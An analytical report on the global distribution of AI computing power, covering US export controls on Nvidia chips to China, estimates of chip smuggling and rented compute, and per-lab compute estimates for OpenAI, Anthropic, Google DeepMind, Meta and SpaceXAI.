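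H200s have therefore reached China, but far fewer than Washington was willing to license. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law those chips had already reached China. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

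Congress may soon make the rules harder to loosen. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico, calls it his first signal of support. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills, none of which is law yet:

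- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and would give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching rules.

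Scott announced his support shortly before opening a hearing with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang told Scott that he regretfully believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. In his opening statement, Scott treated smuggling, sales through third countries and remote access as parts of one problem (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). However, renting chips abroad had been lawful until two weeks earlier.

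Senators asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and Huang did not give a number. The company's history shows how hard it is to enforce a ban that depends on where a buyer has its headquarters. Three weeks after the October 2023 rule extended the ban to Chinese companies abroad, a newly formed Singapore firm took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, though it had no customers and very little money. With a commitment from Alibaba, it then raised billions of dollars and bought chips without needing a licence. McGuire gives this account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), drawing on the New York Times. Investigators still have to establish what Nvidia knew. McGuire adds that, even after the November rule, the controls don't forbid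 selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft allows remote use, as the American rules did until November. This suits China because its labs want foreign users and have few chips to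 sell.

### Whether the controls preserve the lead

McGuire argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms and electricity, which leaves computing power as the only basis for the American lead. In December 2025, he compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei had published. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and under those plans it would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 had a lower rated speed than the one it was already selling, which he took as a sign that SMIC was struggling. DeepSeek has also repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. Companies may not deliver what they plan, and the best chip matters less to a firm that hopes to compete by quantity. But a company has little reason to publish a plan that makes it look weaker, so the evidence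 from Huawei's side is fairly strong.

Huang has long argued the opposite. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure that had given Chinese chipmakers the motive and the state support to develop faster. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, whose engineers then get money, feedback and software written for their chips. Nvidia would profit from the sales Huang was defending, but his argument could still be right.

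Much of the disagreement is about whether a shortage of customers or of machines limits Chinese chip production. The ban on selling Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but the bans on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many it can supply. While Huawei is short of capacity, extra orders do little to raise its output, and the case for the controls is strong. The argument that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency is stronger over a longer period, because guaranteed customers also make it worthwhile for Chinese firms to develop their own machines and memory, which takes years. A policy that preserves the US lead until 2028 could therefore shorten it in the 2030s. However, China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, so the controls did not start that effort, though they may have sped it up.

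Beijing's conduct in 2026 is the best new evidence, and it complicates both sides' arguments. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing restricted that too, even though its companies were short of compute. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell, but it now seems more likely that it wants to stop depending on American suppliers. That supports Huang's view of how the controls affected Chinese policy, but it weakens his case for selling China more chips, because sales can't keep China dependent if its government blocks them. For now, Beijing's import limits are limiting Chinese compute much as a stricter American rule would.

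## Counting AI chips in the United States and China

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 14%, mostly because the estimators counted different things. If an American cloud company installs a thousand chips in Malaysia and rents them to ByteDance, an estimator could correctly assign them to the United States by owner, Malaysia by location, or China by user.

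Most of the detailed counts describe the end of 2025, when the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, so dividing a Chinese figure from one year by a world figure from the next understates China's share by about 70%.

### Counting sales

The most direct method starts from chip companies' sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) covers the flagship AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI then divides those chips among owners, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Chinese buyers are among the easier to identify, because Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for them and Huawei sells its Ascend chips mostly in China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing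 the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time, while five American hyperscalers owned over 70%.

Analysts can check sales figures against the supply of parts. Each chip model needs a known amount of high-bandwidth memory, silicon wafer and packaging capacity, so analysts can use estimated chip sales to estimate the parts consumed. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing that figure with industry analysts' estimates of what suppliers could deliver. The check would catch a large error in the world total, but it can't show who ended up with the chips.

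The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei is the only Chinese designer it includes, although at least nine others have sold AI chips in some quantity. It also counts a chip when the vendor books the revenue, which can be when a server assembler takes delivery, weeks or months before the chip is used.

### Following shipments and buildings

A second method uses customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips (joining the processor and its memory into one unit), so nearly every chip has to cross a border, where officials record it. Epoch AI combines these records with estimates of Chinese production to get its figures of 72% of compute for the United States and about 10% for China since 2022. The gap is widening. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute reached 78%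 in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% of chips but only about 10% of compute, so the average chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere.

Customs records are accurate only if shippers declare their goods correctly. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar case four months later, in which servers were declared as electric components. In both cases the goods were bound for another Asian country.

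Even accurate import records don't show where chips went next. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), citing Taiwanese figures, reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of AI processors in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.9 billion in all of 2024. Malaysia was building large data centres at the time, so some of the increase was certainly for use there, but the import figures alone can't show how much went on to China.

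Other researchers list known data centres and clusters (groups of chips linked to work together) and add up their capacity. These lists are incomplete. The register behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Epoch AI's register of very large data centres listed more than 60 sites, three of them in China, with about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's compute. The 12 million and 27% figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e. That is more than the roughly 36 million that 3.3-fold annual growth from 20 million would give, most likely because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

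The Federal Reserve (2026) warns readers to treat the Chinese figures in such registers as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about Chinese computing is scarce. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* tallies Epoch AI's older cluster register and still gets shares close to the customs figures, at 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China. The agreement is weak evidence because the tally includes only 482 clusters whose owners or observers happened to disclose enough. Registers are more useful for showing how many chips are in one place, which matters for a large training run and can't be determined from sales or customs data.

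### The four sources of Chinese compute

An analyst who wants to know how much compute Chinese companies can use has to add up every way they get it. Aqib Zakaria did so in April 2026, in the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Source | Largest items | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 1.5 million H20s, 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
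| Smuggled | H100s, H200s and B200s | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, 600,000 Ascend 910Bs | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | Clusters in Southeast Asia | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. The choice of unit matters, since H20s make up about three-quarters of the chips in that row but less than half of the H100e. H20s also run models for users better than their rated speed suggests, so the H100e total understates what Chinese companies can do with the chips they bought.

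Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head accounts for about 70,000, Cambricon for 44,000, and seven other firms for the rest. Unit counts are fairly reliable because several of these companies publish shipment figures or are preparing to sell shares. The chips' performance is less certain because outsiders have not tested Huawei's hardware and software thoroughly enough to know how much of the rated speed a lab gets. Not all of these chips were made entirely in China, since TSMC made processors for Huawei in breach of the rules. Domestic output is growing, but from a low base. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

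Rented compute is the largest source and the one about which least is known. Zakaria set a range for each foreign cluster that Chinese companies are known to use. The most important is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and involves ByteDance and Oracle. He added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A computer then drew random values from all these ranges many thousands of times, and he took the middle of the resulting totals. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, properly carries the uncertainty in the ranges through to the total, but the total is still only as reliable as the ranges. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

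A separate post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e, and the upper figure is the most China could be renting after American labs have taken their share. The cloud companies haven't said how much they rent to China, so that figure is possible, but it is far higher than the clusters found so far would suggest.

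The range for the ChinaTalk total is probably too wide for a 90% range. Its limits match the sums of the four sources' low ends (about 1.75 million) and high ends (4.8 million), but the total would reach those limits only if all four sources were at their extremes together. If the errors are independent, the combined range would be nearer 2.2 to 4 million. Independence is doubtful, though, because one unknown can affect two sources at once. For example, a company that can easily rent B200s in Johor has less reason to smuggle them, so an error in one figure may partly cancel an error in the other.

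### How much smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in the country, and the top of the range would be most of it.

The estimate uses two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence, which comes from indictments and press investigations, covers chips leaving lawful supply chains outside China. Resale evidence covers the market inside China where those chips are resold. Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful buyer and reach a final user, so both kinds of evidence should give about the same total.

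Public allegations of diversion cover about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up nine-tenths of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China, which would be about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that senators asked Huang about, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them when it inspected Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e. The ten remaining cases are far smaller, and the smallest involves a college student with six chips.

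Epoch AI first lowers the known total because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. The model allows for the possibility that only half of the Supermicro servers arrived and that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then raises the total to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, so every 100,000 H100e in known cases implies a total of 400,000. A detection rate of 10% would imply 1 million, and a rate of 80% would imply 125,000. Epoch AI chose the rate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where one arrest can expose years of earlier dealing. The resulting median is 530,000, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

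The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by how much each sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in China in mid-2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to stock banned chips. Sales per distributor are much less certain, so Epoch AI uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit to 40,000 for the months in 2025 when Washington had blocked the H20, because the Financial Times reported that one seller sold almost $400 million worth of chips then. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The result is a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

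Epoch AI gets its headline figure by averaging random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. This would be justified if the estimates were independent, but they share some evidence. The servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may be the same ones that prosecutors say Supermicro's employees diverted. A more cautious reader might use the full range covered by the two estimates, from 180,000 to 2.3 million.

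Earlier estimates are lower, mainly because they assume less powerful chips. They all start from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper by the Washington think tank CNAS, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk counted those chips as 140,000 H100e and added 312,000 for 2025, for a total of 452,000. It had raised its 2025 figure by 30%, from 240,000, after the Supermicro indictment appeared. Epoch AI calculates that ChinaTalk's estimate implies 378,000 chips over the two years and that its own implies 466,000. The gap in H100e is larger because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were of the newer Blackwell generation.

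Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This estimate counts individual chips, so it shouldn't be confused with ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000, which is in H100e. On Epoch AI's assumptions about the mix of smuggled chips, the estimate Tavenner cites would be well over 600,000 H100e.

Trade statistics offer a check on smuggling estimates without relying on indictments or interviews. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain this gap well. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, so a smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs. Selling the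 chips is legal in China, so the importer there has much less reason to lie. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

But two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going, so a server that travels from Malaysia to China through Singapore can appear in one country's records but not the other's. Many servers also contain no AI chips. The discrepancy makes large-scale smuggling through Malaysia more likely but does not establish its size. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found further diversion in six months of government records. It counted only chips named in the documents, and concluded that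 its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

### Working back from demand

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tried to check the supply total by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do and how many chips that work would need. He and Zakaria compared their totals only after both had finished.

Corvino first added up the computing needed to run trained models, in everything from chatbots to surveillance cameras, and got the equivalent of 237,000 H100s (H100e) running nonstop. The largest single item was business customers, at about 50,000 H100e. He derived that figure from OpenAI's published data on its business customers and a guess that Chinese demand is 40% of the American level. The 300 million people who use AI casually need only about 1,000 H100e in total. Because chips that serve users are sometimes idle, for example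 at night, he assumed that they run 55% of the time and divided 237,000 by 0.55 to get 431,000 H100e.

For training, he started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised that by half, because he thought Chinese labs understate their compute, and scaled it up to about twenty organisations to reach 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that a training chip runs for four months a year at 80% of capacity, or about 2,340 hours, which gives 128,000 chips. By this estimate, training and serving together need about 558,000 H100e.

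The 558,000 figure is a fifth of the supply total. Corvino reconciled the two by assuming that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, newly installed or held in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, almost exactly Zakaria's number. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

The match is less impressive than it looks, both because the last step is so sensitive and because that step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes idle time, both for chips that serve users and for training chips between runs. If 20% is the share of all chips working at a given moment, as Corvino defines it, he should have divided only the work itself, which is 237,000 H100e for serving users plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing 271,000 by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half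 his published answer. The demand estimate helps rule out extremes such as 200,000 H100e, which would be too few to run China's AI services as they run now, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 2 million from 4 million.

### Official totals in exaflops

Chinese officials publish totals in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. A reader of ChinaTalk's article points to a government speech that puts the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. Converting this to H100e requires knowing the precision, or how many bits represent each number in the calculation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, so the official total equals about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit ones. The larger figure would be close to the 1.8 million that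 ChinaTalk's estimates place inside China, but the similarity means little unless we know which facilities officials counted and whether they included any smuggled chips.

An official Chinese target raises the same problem. According to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), the industry ministry wants to reach that capacity with $532 billion of investment over five years. At 16-bit precision, this would be about 10 million H100e, or half of what the world had at the end of 2025. If the target and the 1,590 exaflops refer to the same kind of operation, the target implies growth of about 44% a year, while world capacity has been more than tripling each year. If China only just met the target, its share of world capacity would probably fall a long way. Planners may have set a number they expect to beat, so the target is poor evidence of what China will have.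 But an American official who cited it as proof of a Chinese surge would be misreading it.

### Why the shares differ

The main estimates for the end of 2025 are consistent once they cover the same sources of chips. The table below uses ChinaTalk's figures and a world total of 20 million H100e. It starts with the sources that Epoch AI's ownership count covers, then adds each source it leaves out.

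| What the count includes | H100e | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Also chips from other Chinese designers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's "just over 5%". The third row covers all chips physically in China, and its 9% is close to the 10% from customs records. That agreement is partly coincidental, because the customs figure runs into 2026 and may not include smuggled chips, depending on which country's officials recorded them. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's would raise the third row to 10% and the fourth to 15%. The dispute over smuggling therefore hardly changes the balance between the two countries, though it matters a good deal for judging how well the controls work.

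The size of the American lead depends on whether one counts chips by owner, location or user. American cloud companies own 16 million H100e, about 14 times the Chinese figure in the first row. The ratio by location is about 7 to 1. The ratio by use is roughly 5 to 1 if Chinese companies rent a million H100e from American owners and Americans use all the rest. The true ratio by use is probably somewhat lower, because European and other customers also rent American chips. China would lead in use only if it rented more than about 7 million H100e, which only the most extreme estimate allows. Otherwise, an American project that claimed to be answering a Chinese lead in compute would be reacting to a lead that does not exist.

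For a Chinese national project, location is probably the most useful of the three. Beijing could order companies to hand over chips on its own territory, including smuggled ones, but Washington can cut off chips rented abroad and has restricted the larger rentals since November. Zakaria discounts rented chips for a different reason, arguing that long-distance communication delays make them unsuitable for large training runs. A reader of the article objects, more persuasively, that distance is not a major obstacle. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, which they can do inside a single data centre in Johor while the researchers send instructions from Beijing. The reader thinks China's own limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger barrier.

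A political decision could also quickly increase China's stock of chips. Admitting the roughly 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong would add about a third to the 1.8 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025. This increase would be nearly as large as the amount Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in over two years.

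## Dividing American compute among the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's largest users of AI chips, but they own almost none. Epoch AI calculates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In 2025 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft.

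The other three large American labs belong to companies that own chips but also use them for other purposes. Google can rent a chip to a customer, give it to its own AI lab, or use it for an older product, such as its system for choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not identify which of these uses is largest among the hyperscalers. Analysts therefore have to estimate each lab's compute separately, from whatever the lab or its suppliers have disclosed.

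### Five estimates for the end of 2025

Epoch AI published rough figures in May in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) refined them in September and added estimates for a year earlier. All figures below are in millions of H100e.

| Lab | End of 2025, as estimated in May | End of 2025, median in September | 90% range | End of 2024, median |
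|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 to 5 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 0.42 |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 0.21 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of Meta's 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 0.25 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.79 | 0.20 |

OpenAI probably had more compute than Anthropic, and SpaceXAI probably had the least of the five labs. Any claim about whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had the most is close to a guess, because OpenAI's estimated range lies entirely inside DeepMind's.

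The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, an analyst needs to know which kinds of chip OpenAI had and how much power each kind draws.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.8 million chips

Epoch AI's conversion starts from three assumptions:

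- The 1.9 gigawatts covers the computing equipment only, and not the cooling or other losses in the building. Epoch AI gives this a 90% chance of being right.
- An H100 or H200 draws about 1,453 watts once it has been given its share of the server and network. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts and has 2.53 times the rated speed of an H100.
- OpenAI had about 1.48 of the older chips for each Blackwell. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that its stock resembles what Nvidia was selling as the stock grew.

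Together, 1.48 older chips and one GB200 draw 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090, or about 4,240 watts, and supply 1.48 + 2.53, or 4.01 H100e. That is about 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.8 million H100e for 1,900 megawatts.

The published median is a little lower, at 1.74 million, because the full model also includes some A100s, which do less computation per watt, and allows for a 10% chance that OpenAI was quoting the power of whole buildings. In that case the computing equipment would draw less than 1.9 gigawatts, and the estimate would fall to between 1.1 and 1.6 million.

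The mix of chips matters even more. A supply of 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. So anyone who compares two labs' compute by gigawatts alone, as newspapers often do, may be badly wrong.

Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025. At cloud prices at the time, that would pay for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year. This agreement is good support for the result because the two methods share very little data. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.

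### Labs that disclose less

Anthropic had not published its power capacity, but OpenAI estimated it at 1.4 gigawatts in a memo to investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, while Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion was only 42% of OpenAI's. If the estimate is wrong, it may therefore be too high, even though OpenAI had an obvious reason to make a competitor look small. The gap between capacity and spending could also arise because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip.

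About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which supply only about 754 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI therefore uses an average of 865 for Anthropic instead of 945, and estimates its total at 1.19 million H100e. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

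SpaceXAI's chips are easier to count because most of them are at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and their owner, SpaceX, is now a public company. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-generation Nvidia chips and 30,000 Blackwells, or about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e. The lab probably rented some tens of thousands more. The main doubt is whether any of Colossus 2's second phase was running by New Year. When Epoch AI launched its data on the labs, its estimate for SpaceXAI was slightly lower, at 615,000.

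The hard part of estimating Google DeepMind's compute is separating it from the rest of Google's. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, three-quarters of them TPUs, and Epoch AI assumes that about 3.4 million were installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. That half includes chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic and chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the running total, or 1.58 million H100e.

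Both percentages are largely guesswork, and some evidence suggests they are too low. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mostly covers shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google also gets its TPUs far more cheaply than OpenAI can rent Nvidia chips. Analysts at SemiAnalysis think DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. But if the cloud business had half, only a tenth would be left for Search, advertising and free Gemini users, which seems too little.

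Meta's figure has the same weakness. Of its 2.3 million H100e, perhaps 1.7 million were running, and Epoch AI attributes about half of those to the frontier lab. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, where large AI models choose the posts and advertisements people see. Later in the year, Mark Zuckerberg hired expensive researchers and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". It isn't clear how much of that compute had arrived by December.

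The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in what they include. Cloud companies sell access to both labs' models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the chips that do this work, so Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI did not pay for, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. They are better left out of an estimate of what OpenAI could train, because OpenAI probably couldn't have moved them to research.

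### Who had the other ten million

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Buyers had not yet installed all of the 20 million sold by then. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five labs were using 38% of them. If it took two quarters, about 12 million were running and their share would be half. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, so the five labs were probably still below half.

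On the one-quarter assumption, other users had about 10 million H100e. By the estimates above, Google's products other than DeepMind's would have used about 0.7 million of these and Meta's recommendation systems about 0.8 million. Microsoft may have used up to 0.4 million to run OpenAI's models. Chinese companies owned about 1.2 million, not counting smuggled chips, and may have rented another million abroad. That leaves about 6 million. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but suggests that the remaining users include smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, and developers of AI for images, sound, biology and robots. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own labs, but little about them is public.

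Customers had already contracted for much of this remainder, so it was not all spare capacity. A lab that wants more has to outbid them. Epoch AI links buying by OpenAI and Anthropic to a rise of about 30% in AI chip rental prices in the first months of 2026.

### SpaceX becomes a landlord

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX was willing to rent out Colossus 1 because it had run into delays and mismatched chips when trying to connect it to its other data centres. Pooling several labs' chips would likely cause similar problems.

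The two companies then enlarged the deal several times, and by October the agreements allowed for up to $120.5 billion of spending through 2029. All the capacity was due by December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). SpaceX's other tenants include Google, which agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips (probably about 280,000 H100e), and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, which pays $150 million.

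Google's contract works out to roughly $3,300 a month for each H100e, or about $4.50 an hour. Large customers were paying about $1.50 an hour in 2025. At Google's rate, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e, nearly as much as it had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. It would be renting more if the older chips in Colossus 1 are cheaper.

SpaceX's own lab has gained much less. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would give SpaceX about 2.1 million with Colossus 1. At Google's price, the three tenants would have about 1.3 million of that. SpaceXAI would keep about 0.8 million, only a little more than it had at the end of 2025, although SpaceX would by then own nearly four times as much. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that these rentals now bring in more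 than half of SpaceX's revenue.

Elon Musk's target for Colossus 2 is more than a million chips by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), which draws on Reuters. If they were all Blackwells, they would come to about 2.5 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's forecast. Musk has also said that Anthropic wants another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, five times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 (Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk*). No contract for those 10 gigawatts is public.

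These arrangements could also end quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one of the two agreements and from March on the other. By June 2027, Anthropic could therefore lose close to a million H100e, and SpaceXAI or a higher bidder could gain them. Any count of compute by lab may be out of date within months, even if no new capacity is built.

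### Contracts measured in gigawatts

Most of the compute the labs have bought does not exist yet. inter.capital lists two contracts that Anthropic signed in April 2026, one for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's chips and one for about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs, to be supplied from 2027. By October Anthropic had contracted for about 15 gigawatts in all, but Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could match only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of that to particular sites.

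The sums of money are harder to interpret. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes a total of $542 billion to $567 billion from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) warns that several of the prospectus's figures overlap and cannot simply be added together. Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion of commitments that can be cancelled or that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals. The gigawatt figures are therefore better read as Anthropic's hopes than as a forecast.

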